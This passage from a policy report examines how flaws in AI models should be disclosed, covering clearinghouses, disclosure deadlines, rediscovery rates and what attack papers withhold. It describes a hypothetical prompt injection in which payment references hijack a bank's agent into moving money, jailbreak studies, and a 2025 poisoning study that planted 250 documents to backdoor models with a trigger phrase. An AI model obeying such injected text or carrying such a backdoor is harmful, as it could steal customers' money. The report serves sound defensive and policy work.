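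A single form also creates risks. An attacker who broke into a central store of reports could learn of many unfixed flaws at once. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not keeping reports by default, though each recipient still has a copy. Easier reporting may also bring more weak reports, which could slow down makers that already struggle with triage. FLARE-AI's designers don't name an ISAC among the recipients, so the 40 banks in the earlier example might learn of a flaw only when CERT/CC published its note, unless someone had warned them separately.

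### Proposals for a clearinghouse

FLARE-AI helps a finder send a report, but it doesn't decide whether the report is correct or make anyone respond. Several proposals would give those jobs to an independent body. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee called for coordinated flaw disclosure, in which independent adjudicators would settle disputes about whether a reported AI flaw was valid. Organisers tried this at the hacker conference DEF CON that year. Participants received documents stating what a model was for and submitted reports with statistical evidence. A panel ruled when they and the model's representatives disagreed. The trial showed that adjudication could work at an organised event, but a maker that hasn't agreed to take part could ignore the panel.

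*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, developed the idea by proposing a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would receive standardised reports and route them to everyone able to help, from training data suppliers to app developers. It would tell the public about flaws after a delay, set the length of that delay for sensitive flaws, and consider makers' requests for more time. FLARE-AI carries out the routing part of this plan.

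The clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and outside specialists would help it grade the reports on a common scale. It would notify all affected AI makers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the people who found the flaws publish and receive credit, pay them from a fund supplied by the makers, and release statistics on how often each company's safeguards failed and how long repairs took.

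The plan's greatest strength is that no single company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely or decide alone how serious it was. If the four makers disagreed about the researcher's jailbreak, the clearinghouse would still give it one grade and one publication date. Public statistics would also give slow companies a reason to improve, even if the clearinghouse had no power to punish them.

The plan would still need makers to cooperate and pay, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to grade them harshly. Identity checks might keep out criminals posing as researchers, but they would also deter finders who want anonymity because they fear legal trouble. Notifying governments immediately could be contentious after the Fable 5 suspension, since a maker may worry that officials will restrict its model before it can respond. Having so many recipients also makes a leak more likely.

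These objections don't apply equally to every report. A clearinghouse could tell makers the full method and give government bodies only the severity and the affected models until a fix was ready. It could also let finders identify themselves to it while staying anonymous to the makers. Funding is a harder problem, though public money for part of the work would help. According to Carnegie Mellon University, recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and CERT/CC and FLARE-AI could form part of its reporting chain. Unless such a body also covered jailbreaks unrelated to hacking, the finder of the scam e-mail jailbreak would still have to write to each maker separately.

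## How long should a finder wait before publishing?

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually give the maker between 30 and 120 days before publishing, or about a week if attackers are already using the flaw. These periods are getting shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait. A flaw in an AI model that nobody can completely fix needs a deadline too, but on that date the finder should probably publish a general warning and keep the working attack private.

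### What a deadline does

A deadline gives the maker time to prepare a fix but prevents it from putting the fix off indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent over a decade letting makers choose when to disclose flaws. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months under that policy, and some never came. A maker has little reason to hurry if it thinks that the only person who knows about a flaw is a researcher who will wait for the fix.

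Makers did much better with a 90-day deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, so Project Zero published only 60 without a fix. There is no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from handling other finders' reports later.

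CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives another reason for publishing on a fixed date. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish by themselves to force the maker to act. Other finders never contact the maker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* describes a pseudonymous researcher who used OpenAI's models to look for flaws and, in June 2026, released more than 30 exploits without telling the software's maintainers. Another researcher had reported the most severe of these flaws through formal channels, but an embargo agreed with one finder does not stop another from publishing.

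### The current rules

CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on Bugtraq, and it still applies. CERT/CC thinks a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes earlier if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the remedy requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

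Google's Project Zero used to follow a "90+30" rule. The maker had 90 days to release a fix, and if it met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix for users to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a fix on day 47 and publication on day 77. On 13 November 2026 the team replaced this rule with a policy called "Full X", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes after 90 days, whether or not the maker has released a fix. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

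Makers objected to cutting the deadline immediately. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that they feared this would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still learning to work faster. They also said it could make them neglect more severe flaws reported by other finders, and that makers who had no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero staged the reduction but kept the final figure.

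Anthropic and OpenAI need such policies because their models now find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently gives makers 90 days. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, makers will have 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic may add 14 days if the maker is making progress, and it aims for seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If a maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

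OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no publication date. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond. That flexibility could help a struggling volunteer project. However, the maker can't tell when OpenAI will stop waiting, and Project Zero's researchers had found open-ended waiting ineffective.

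The rules can set quite different publication dates for the same flaw. The table shows days from the first report and doesn't account for extensions or ongoing attacks.

| Finder | Maker fixes it on day 20 | Maker fixes it on day 80 | Maker never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
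| Anthropic, serious flaws, from January 2027 | 20, full details on 50 | 30 | 30 |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date |

Project Zero's present rule keeps details secret for longer than its old rule did when a maker fixes a flaw quickly, unless the maker asks for earlier publication. Slow makers get less time than before.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. The simple test earlier in this report supports that view because the size of each firm's loss cancelled out. A severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it while the finder stays silent, but it also does more damage if the finder publishes it before anyone has a fix. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense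 if makers can fix those first, which they often can.

Finders don't always keep to their own deadlines. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit and were still unpublished. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports on serious flaws, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The extra time may have been kind to the maintainers, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without publication will probably take the next less seriously.

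### Announcing that a flaw exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains that the aim is to alert firms that build on other firms' products. A phone company, for instance, may be slow to pick up a fix that its chip supplier finished weeks ago, and users remain exposed until it does. After seeing the announcement, the phone company can ask its supplier about the fix.

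Willis denied that such a notice would help attackers, because it contains no technical details and everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That argument was reasonable when finding the flaw took a specialist weeks, but it is weaker if an attacker can have an AI model search the named product. The notice would be useful to banks only if they could act on it. "Someone has reported a flaw in this supplier's agent" would let a cautious bank suspend transfers, but it wouldn't tell the bank that payment references were the problem.

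### How rediscovery limits safe silence

A finder could wait as long as the maker liked if nobody else knew about the flaw or could find it. The two best-known estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw both date from 2017 and differ by a factor of about three.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They looked for flaws that two or more people had reported independently, and estimated that this happens to 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of just over 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection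 in a year. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the data each team had. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people search for flaws, often for rewards, and counted duplicate reports to the makers. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from people who meant to keep using them and so had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. They could also count a rediscovery only when it became public, so they would have missed a flaw that two spy agencies had each found and kept secret. The higher rate is therefore a better guide for a flaw in a popular product, and the lower one for an obscure flaw that took great skill to find. Neither rate measures how often criminals in particular rediscover flaws.

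To turn a yearly rate into a risk for a given wait, suppose the rate r is constant. The chance that nobody else finds the flaw in one year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − r)^t. The chance that someone does is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^t.

For a 90-day wait, t is 90/365, or about 0.25. With r at 20%, the chance of rediscovery is 1 − 0.8^0.25, or a little over 5%. The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show what happens if rediscovery becomes normal.

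| Yearly rate | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 16% |
| 20% (top of Herr and colleagues' range) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 49% |
| 90% (invented) | 17% | 43% | 99.9% |

At either of the 2017 rates, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by only a few percentage points, and could easily do more harm than good if the maker needed the time. At a rate of 90%, it reduces the risk by about 26 points.

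The formula assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, which is probably inaccurate. For a yearly rate of 20%, it implies that about 3.6% of flaws will have a second finder within 60 days, but Herr and colleagues found 13.9% for Android. Rediscoveries seem to cluster, perhaps because researchers examine the same new feature or try the same new tool at the same time. The first weeks of an embargo may therefore be riskier than the formula implies, even without AI.

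### What AI has changed

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies with current models. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no rate. Project Zero says it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Other people have similar tools, so rediscovery may be increasing too.

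In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this case and two others that Anand had collected. In one of those, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute the Linux operating system. Other people who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

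Anand was arguing that the 90-day window is dead, so he chose cases that support him. An online shop's checkout is also easy for many people to test. Still, the Linux case shows that even a five-day embargo can fail, and that embargo had the disadvantage of several parties waiting for one another.

Waiting after the fix has become less useful too. Attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Anand did this in 30 minutes for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, with a language model's help. He is an expert and built only a test exploit, so 30 minutes is closer to a lower limit than an average. The security firm Mandiant measured real attacks in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) and found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. Most of that fall came before language models were much use for writing exploits,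 so AI has accelerated an existing trend.

Project Zero now plans as if attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack, so it has dropped its 30-day wait. Anthropic kept a 30-day wait before publishing full details, although its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that models excel at this kind of reverse engineering. The wait probably does little against capable attackers. It may still protect users who are slow to install patches from people who can copy an exploit but not build one, though it also leaves a bank's staff with less information about which patch to install first.

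### More reports than makers can handle

Advocates of shorter deadlines assume that makers can work faster. AI does help makers write fixes, but it also leads to far more reports for them to handle. VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told ITPro that security teams were "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'".

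By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, about 12% of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, and more than 3,000 had gone out without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Even with generous allowances for both, maintainers had a long queue of flaws to patch. Outside reviewers had an even longer queue, having examined only 6,376 of the almost 38,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced.

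Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero wrote that in 2026 volunteer projects took under 30 days to fix each flaw the team reported, except one that took 31. The team's public table supports her. The volunteers behind FreeType, a program for displaying fonts, took four days at most. The table also shows that larger organisations were often slower. Of the 57 reports the team had closed by 3 November, makers had dealt with 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's Android and Pixel products.

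A project that receives one careful report from Project Zero can set aside other work to fix the bug, but it can't do that for fifty reports. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up" under the new deadlines. Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, and includes a proposed patch where it can. These measures seem at least as important as the length of the deadline.

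### The debate on oss-security

Open-source maintainers discussed the problem in spring 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software (Openwall, 2026). Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several projects, was worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a researcher who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot might make it easier for the next user to find. He asked whether shorter embargoes would help. They might, since a new model usually appears months after its makers collect the training data, but shorter embargoes wouldn't stop another researcher's model from finding the flaw unaided.

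Stanley was tempted to go further and suggested that maintainers could stop "trying to pretend there's any point" to an embargo if the finder used a language model, since they could assume that anyone else could find the flaw easily. Alan Coopersmith replied that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree, and cited the Linux kernel and several programs that look up internet addresses.

ROI AI (2026), a company's sales account, replied in defence of secrecy in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own speed, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that secrecy brings its own burdens, which can delay the patch. Whether those burdens are justified depends on who else has run the same tool. An honest second finder sends the maintainers a duplicate report, but a criminal one starts attacking while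 everyone else is keeping the flaw secret. Bachmeyer also suspected that he was arguing with a bot promoting a product, though that doesn't settle whether its argument was right.

Stanley's assumption is too broad. A flaw that one cheap scan reveals is nearly public already, but one that took an expert and an unreleased model two weeks to find may not be. Duplicate reports are better evidence that a flaw is nearly public than the finder's choice of tool. Bachmeyer suggested that if several people report the same flaw, the maintainers can drop the embargo and fix it in the open. That would have been sensible for Anand's online shop by the second or third report. Finders could help by recording roughly how much effort and what kind of model the discovery took.

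### Legal clocks

The deadlines described so far are private policies, which finders can change or ignore. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal deadlines for manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty covers products already on sale.

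The 24-hour deadline applies only after an attack, so a maker that receives a researcher's report of an unexploited flaw doesn't have to notify anyone within that time. The Act also doesn't set a date on which the researcher may publish. The authorities don't publish every warning, and the national team can delay passing one to other countries' teams if, for example, a coordinated disclosure is under way. However, the maker must tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

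If a supplier sold banks the agent with the payment-reference weakness, and thieves began exploiting that weakness, the supplier would probably have to report it within a day. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include prompt injection. It is less clear whether the Act covers a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, and a supplier that offers its agent purely as an online service may fall outside the Act.

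A 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced federal agencies' fixed deadlines for patching known exploited vulnerabilities with a risk score, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The directive applies to the agencies running the software, whereas the European deadline applies to its makers.

### A deadline for a flaw with no complete fix

Existing policies set opposite precedents for flaws that are hard to fix. CERT/CC and Anthropic allow extra time when the fix requires changing a technical standard, and Project Zero gave makers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors. But the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to makers, allows less time when a maker's first patch didn't work. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) gives the Initiative's usual limit as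 120 days. After a failed patch, this drops to 30 days if the flaw is critical and the Initiative expects attacks, 60 if the patch gives some protection, and 90 for less severe flaws.

Waiting longer is worthwhile if it leads to a complete fix. Prompt injection may never have one, so the finder should wait only as long as the maker needs to reduce the risk. Thirty to 45 days seems reasonable for that. Anthropic took less than three weeks to add a classifier against the technique Amazon reported in Fable 5, although the model was offline and the US government was waiting. Retraining a model would take longer, but the finder needn't wait for every improvement the maker might make.

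Project Zero's fixed date suits model flaws in one respect, because it avoids arguments over whether a flaw has been fixed. The team stopped asking that question because it kept having to negotiate the answer with makers. With a jailbreak, the argument could go on indefinitely, since the finder can show that a variation succeeds even after the maker shows that the reported wording fails.

The finder can keep to her deadline by publishing only the existence of the weakness, its success rate and the available mitigations. Project Zero defended releasing full details of unfixed flaws partly by arguing that one flaw is usually only a piece of a working attack, and that anyone able to supply the other pieces could manage without Project Zero's help. That argument may not apply to AI agents, because the message that makes a bank's agent transfer money may be the entire attack.

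The 30 to 45 days give the maker time to work on the model. Banks can restrict their agents as soon as they hear about the weakness, so a private warning to them can come much earlier if a trustworthy channel exists. If thieves are already using the attack, the seven-day limit that Anthropic and Project Zero apply to exploited software flaws is a better guide for when to warn the public.

A maker's refusal to fix a flaw needs different treatment in AI than in software. Project Zero publishes the details when a maker says it won't fix a flaw, and under VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* the agreed timeline may no longer apply. In software, a refusal often means that the maker doesn't consider the flaw dangerous. Google's exclusion of jailbreaks from its reward programme doesn't mean that Google considers them safe, so a finder who took it as permission to publish a working jailbreak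 could do real harm. She can still go to a coordinator and publish a general warning.

When several makers share the weakness, the date the waiting period starts matters as much as its length. Suppose the researcher reports the payment-reference attack to one maker on 1 March, discovers on 25 March that it works on a second maker's model, and publishes on 31 March, leaving the second maker six days to respond. She could avoid this by testing other models before the waiting period starts, or by giving the second maker more time unless there are signs of attacks. For software flaws that affect many projects at once, Anthropic's policy is to notify the affected parties before publication and give every maintainer the information and support needed to respond.

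Makers may not welcome the same treatment for their own models. In one version of its HackerOne rules, Anthropic asks outside finders to tell nobody about a vulnerability in its systems until it gives written permission, and the passage sets no time limit. Anthropic could reasonably want longer than 30 days for a flaw in a model, but a finder with no deadline is in the same position as Project Zero's researchers before they had deadlines.

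## What do researchers publish about attacks on AI, and what do they withhold?

Researchers who attack AI systems usually publish what they found, how often the attack worked and roughly how they did it. They differ over whether to release the exact prompts, data and code, and whether to tell the makers of the affected systems before publishing. Because an AI flaw may never be completely fixed, researchers may have to withhold some of that material permanently.

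### The parts of an attack paper

An attack paper has several parts that its authors can release separately. The table imagines a paper about the payment-reference weakness, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Payment references can take over a bank's agent | Banks can restrict their agents | A hint about where to look |
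| Success rates | It worked on one model in 12 of 200 attempts | Banks can judge the urgency and compare suppliers | They learn which models are weakest and how many tries to expect |
| Method | The general approach behind the messages | Makers can train their models against similar attacks | Enough for a skilled attacker |
| Prompts or data | The messages that worked | Makers can reproduce the attack and test a fix | Enough for anyone who can copy and paste |
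| Code | A program that writes and tries new messages | Researchers can repeat the test on new models | Unskilled attackers can work on a large scale |

Banks get most of what they need from the first two parts, while makers and other researchers benefit more from the last three. Leaving out the code may only delay when it appears. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication without practical tools often prompts further work that makes the attack easier to use. They also suggest that researchers could favour defenders by putting extra effort into defensive tools and releasing them more freely than their other work.

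Researchers have less to withhold when they design their experiments carefully. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, praise a study of how attackers might recover private data from a language model. The researchers planted invented private records in the training data and tried to recover them, so their results exposed no real person. Whoever found the payment-reference weakness could similarly use a copy of the agent with made-up accounts.

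### Cases since 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published a paper and a small version of the model. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November 2019. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later released a similar model in full, he said that they were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. The team behind Grover, the fake-news model, published its code and gave the larger model to researchers who asked by e-mail, then released it to everyone several months later.

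GPT-2 was OpenAI's own model, and the risk was that people might misuse it, so OpenAI had no other developer to warn. Most later cases involved weaknesses in other people's work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed that an attacker could realistically poison (plant harmful material in) the huge training sets that developers collect from the web. In the same year, a team including Carlini got ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training data. In 2024 he and others recovered part of a commercial OpenAI model by sending it ordinary queries.

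Two more recent studies show current practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a language model. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested how well the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold up over several turns of conversation.

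| Case | Who heard first | When the researchers published | What they withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The public | Paper at once, largest version after nine months | The larger versions, for fear of mass-produced fake news and reviews |
| Thirteen broken defences, 2020 | The defences' designers | After telling them | No restriction mentioned |
| Poisoning of web-scale training sets, 2023 | The maintainers of the affected datasets | After telling them | Little, and they recommended cheap defences |
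| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | OpenAI | After 90 days | Little, since the paper included a prompt that had worked |
| Partial model theft, 2024 | OpenAI | After OpenAI had mitigated the risk | The internal size of one model, at OpenAI's request |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | No advance notice mentioned in the ethics statement | – | Code and data, which might help attackers |
| *ADVERSA*, 2026 | No maker | Without a waiting period | Exact prompts, which might help attackers, and two of the test objectives |

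In the cases from 2020 to 2024, the researchers could identify someone to tell, and in some cases that party could take specific action. Lent and colleagues cite the 2024 model theft as a good example of coordinated disclosure, because the researchers reported it to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded. The number the researchers withheld differs from a working prompt because it would reveal something about OpenAI's design, and withholding it probably protects the company more than its users.

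Carlini worked on five of the seven cases, so the table may say more about one circle of researchers than about the field.

### The 2025 poisoning study

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would behave normally until it read a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

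Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models are much easier to poison than people thought. UK AISI pointed out that almost anyone can put such documents online.

The researchers acknowledged that their paper might encourage people to try such attacks. They published anyway because the attacks they used were already in print, they released no code or data, and they hadn't shown that a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that makes a model safe to release. They also argued that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after an attacker has planted the documents. Developers who believe that an attack is impossible won't look for it. Anthropic said it was sharing the findings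 to encourage research on both the attacks and the mitigations.

The argument about the order of events is reasonable, but it depends on developers being able to reliably find 250 bad documents among many millions. The researchers themselves call for defences that work on such small numbers. Withholding the code probably made little difference to capable attackers, because the number 250 is the most useful fact for them, and the paper couldn't report its main finding without it. Defenders also need that number most, because it tells developers that screening only for poison that makes up a noticeable percentage of the data isn't enough. Publication seems justified, mainly because the warning was new and concerned everyone who trains models on web text, a group too large and scattered to notify privately.

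### Withheld prompts and no notice

*ADVERSA* names the general strategies behind its successful jailbreaks, such as presenting a request as academic work, but not the exact wording. The author reasoned that precise templates could help attackers more than they would help research. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask for the full material. The paper also omits its descriptions of two of the harmful objectives it tested, and only verified AI safety researchers can get summaries of them.

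The author notified none of the three makers, because the strategies were widely known and the study had found "no novel technical vulnerability". That is not very consistent with withholding the exact prompts. If the prompts could help attackers, they could also help the makers, and the author could have sent them privately without helping attackers. Few channels take jailbreaks, so the author might have had trouble finding anyone to accept the prompts and had reason to expect little from a report. Still, an e-mail to each company would have taken little effort.

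Both recent studies defend publication partly on the grounds that similar attacks had already been published. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count that argument, for the reasons given earlier. The argument is stronger for a general strategy, which any attacker can look up, than for a new finding about how well the strategy works on current models.

### How often papers report telling the maker

Lent and colleagues looked for evidence of coordinated disclosure in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They read the sections where authors usually discuss disclosure, then searched the text for words like "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the papers mentioned telling a system's maker before publishing, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all.

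None of the papers reported notifying anyone, but some researchers may have written to a maker without mentioning it. The sample also includes papers that propose defences, and many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones such as BERT, for which a warning would have achieved little. However, even the papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't report a warning. The sample came from language-technology conferences, so it doesn't show what happens at security conferences, which have stricter rules. Lent and colleagues fear that practice is worse among preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where much of the work on attacks appears.

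Vendors were also slow to invite reports. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), in 2016 academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it. Seven years later, in 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that their disclosure policies covered such attacks.

Disclosure is harder in large studies, because reviewers encourage researchers to test many models and researchers have to correspond personally with each maker. Lent and colleagues nevertheless recommend telling makers 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For an open model with no obvious contact, they suggest writing to its makers or posting a notice where people download it. Because a public notice is itself a disclosure, it should probably only ask for a private contact.

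### What conferences require

USENIX expected researchers submitting to its 2026 security symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, to disclose vulnerabilities to the responsible party as soon as they discovered them. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors hadn't done this before submitting it and couldn't show convincingly that waiting was better for users. Authors had to state whom they had told and what happened next. For a widespread flaw, USENIX suggested going through a coordinator instead of, or as well as, contacting each maker.

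Every paper also needed an ethics appendix covering everyone the research or its publication might affect. Authors couldn't justify their work just by citing an earlier paper that had done the same thing. According to the guidelines, not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

USENIX's preliminary rules for 2027 are looser. They strongly encourage the ethics appendix but no longer require it, and refer authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers will still assess each paper's ethics and may reject it on those grounds. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, suggests why the organisers may have relaxed the requirement. When USENIX first made an ethics section mandatory, in 2025, over 20% of submissions failed in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked one. Several of the 20 researchers interviewed warned that too many rules would lead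 to box-ticking, with authors asking a language model to write the section. A rule that authors can satisfy with generated text won't protect many users, though 20 interviews can't show how common this practice is.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy sets a later deadline for 2027. It strongly recommends that authors disclose a vulnerability before submitting their paper, and requires them to do so by the date they must answer the reviewers' questions. The chairs allow a longer delay only in exceptional cases. Reviewers can treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject a paper, and a research ethics committee examines the papers they flag.

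These rules clearly cover a paper on the payment-reference weakness, since banks are using the agent and its supplier can restrict it. It is less clear whether they cover a jailbreak paper, whose author could argue, as *ADVERSA* did, that the general weakness is well known and there is nothing new to disclose. Both conferences also let authors post a preprint during review, so the attack may be public before anyone asks whom the authors warned.

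The main machine-learning conferences have approached the matter differently. In 2025, NeurIPS used a checklist to ask authors about safeguards if they were releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and ICML required a statement about their work's wider impact. Neither conference used these to ask whether authors had notified the maker of a model they attacked. A researcher with a new attack on a commercial model may therefore face different expectations depending on where she submits it.

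### How much detail defenders need

The best argument for publishing an attack in full is that people who design defences tend to test them only against attacks they know about. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen defences that were already in print. The researchers sent their results to the designers, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed them. If the paper had reported only that the defences failed, the next designer would have learned little about how to test a new one. The researchers accepted that someone might use their methods against a real system, but thought that the help to designers significantly outweighed this risk.

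That decision was relatively easy because they didn't believe any system in use relied on those defences. Publishing the same detail about an agent that can move customers' money would immediately put people at risk.

Lent and colleagues make a more general case for releasing code. They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and patches, so leaving out the code may slow defenders down more than attackers. This is probably true of a skilled gang that expects to make money from the attack. It is less convincing for the much larger number of people who would run a ready-made program but couldn't write one. Lent and colleagues do allow exceptions, but they say that researchers who decide their code is too dangerous to release should explain why in the paper and consider whether the paper should be public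 at all.

The argument for withholding working attack prompts is that many defenders can't do much with them when there is no fix. A bank can restrict its agent without seeing the prompts, and the finder can send them privately to the model's maker. Publishing them mainly adds three groups of readers: independent researchers, small makers the finder didn't think to contact, and attackers. The decision to publish depends largely on whether the first two groups can get the prompts some other way.

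If an attack still works on systems in use, the finder can usually describe the method in general terms in the public warning recommended earlier, and send the prompts to the maker of every affected model. Publishing everything makes more sense when the targets are research models, or when neither the attack nor its variants still work on anything people rely on.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

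Even when withholding details is the right decision, it makes a finding harder to check. Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, but leaves out the jailbreak and the requests. Readers can't tell whether the requests were dangerous or trivial, whether the scoring was fair, or whether next year's model still has the problem. A company selling a defence could exaggerate the threat, and the model's maker could dismiss a genuine finding as exaggerated. Most signatories of the open letter on Fable 5 were in the same position as these readers.

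Independent researchers can sometimes check a claim by rebuilding the withheld material, as students did with GPT-2. But publishing their version removed much of the protection that OpenAI had hoped to gain by delaying its release. Rebuilding can also be too expensive. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiment, and few universities could repeat that even with the original code. Their smaller experiments used public models, so they are easier to check, and they gave the same general result.

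Papers sometimes lack code for reasons other than safety. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers in their sample were effectively closed-source, a figure that includes papers with broken links or empty repositories as well as those that offered no code. Readers usually can't tell whether code was withheld out of caution or missing through neglect unless the authors explain.

USENIX now asks authors who withhold material to explain why. Its 2026 rules let them withhold material to prevent misuse "before defenses are deployed", which left it unclear what to do about a flaw that may never have a full defence. Under the 2027 rules, authors can give "adversarial risk" as a reason. USENIX asks them to share the material with reviewers in confidence where possible, even if nobody else will see it. This is a useful compromise, though reviewers have limited time and may not run the attack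 themselves.

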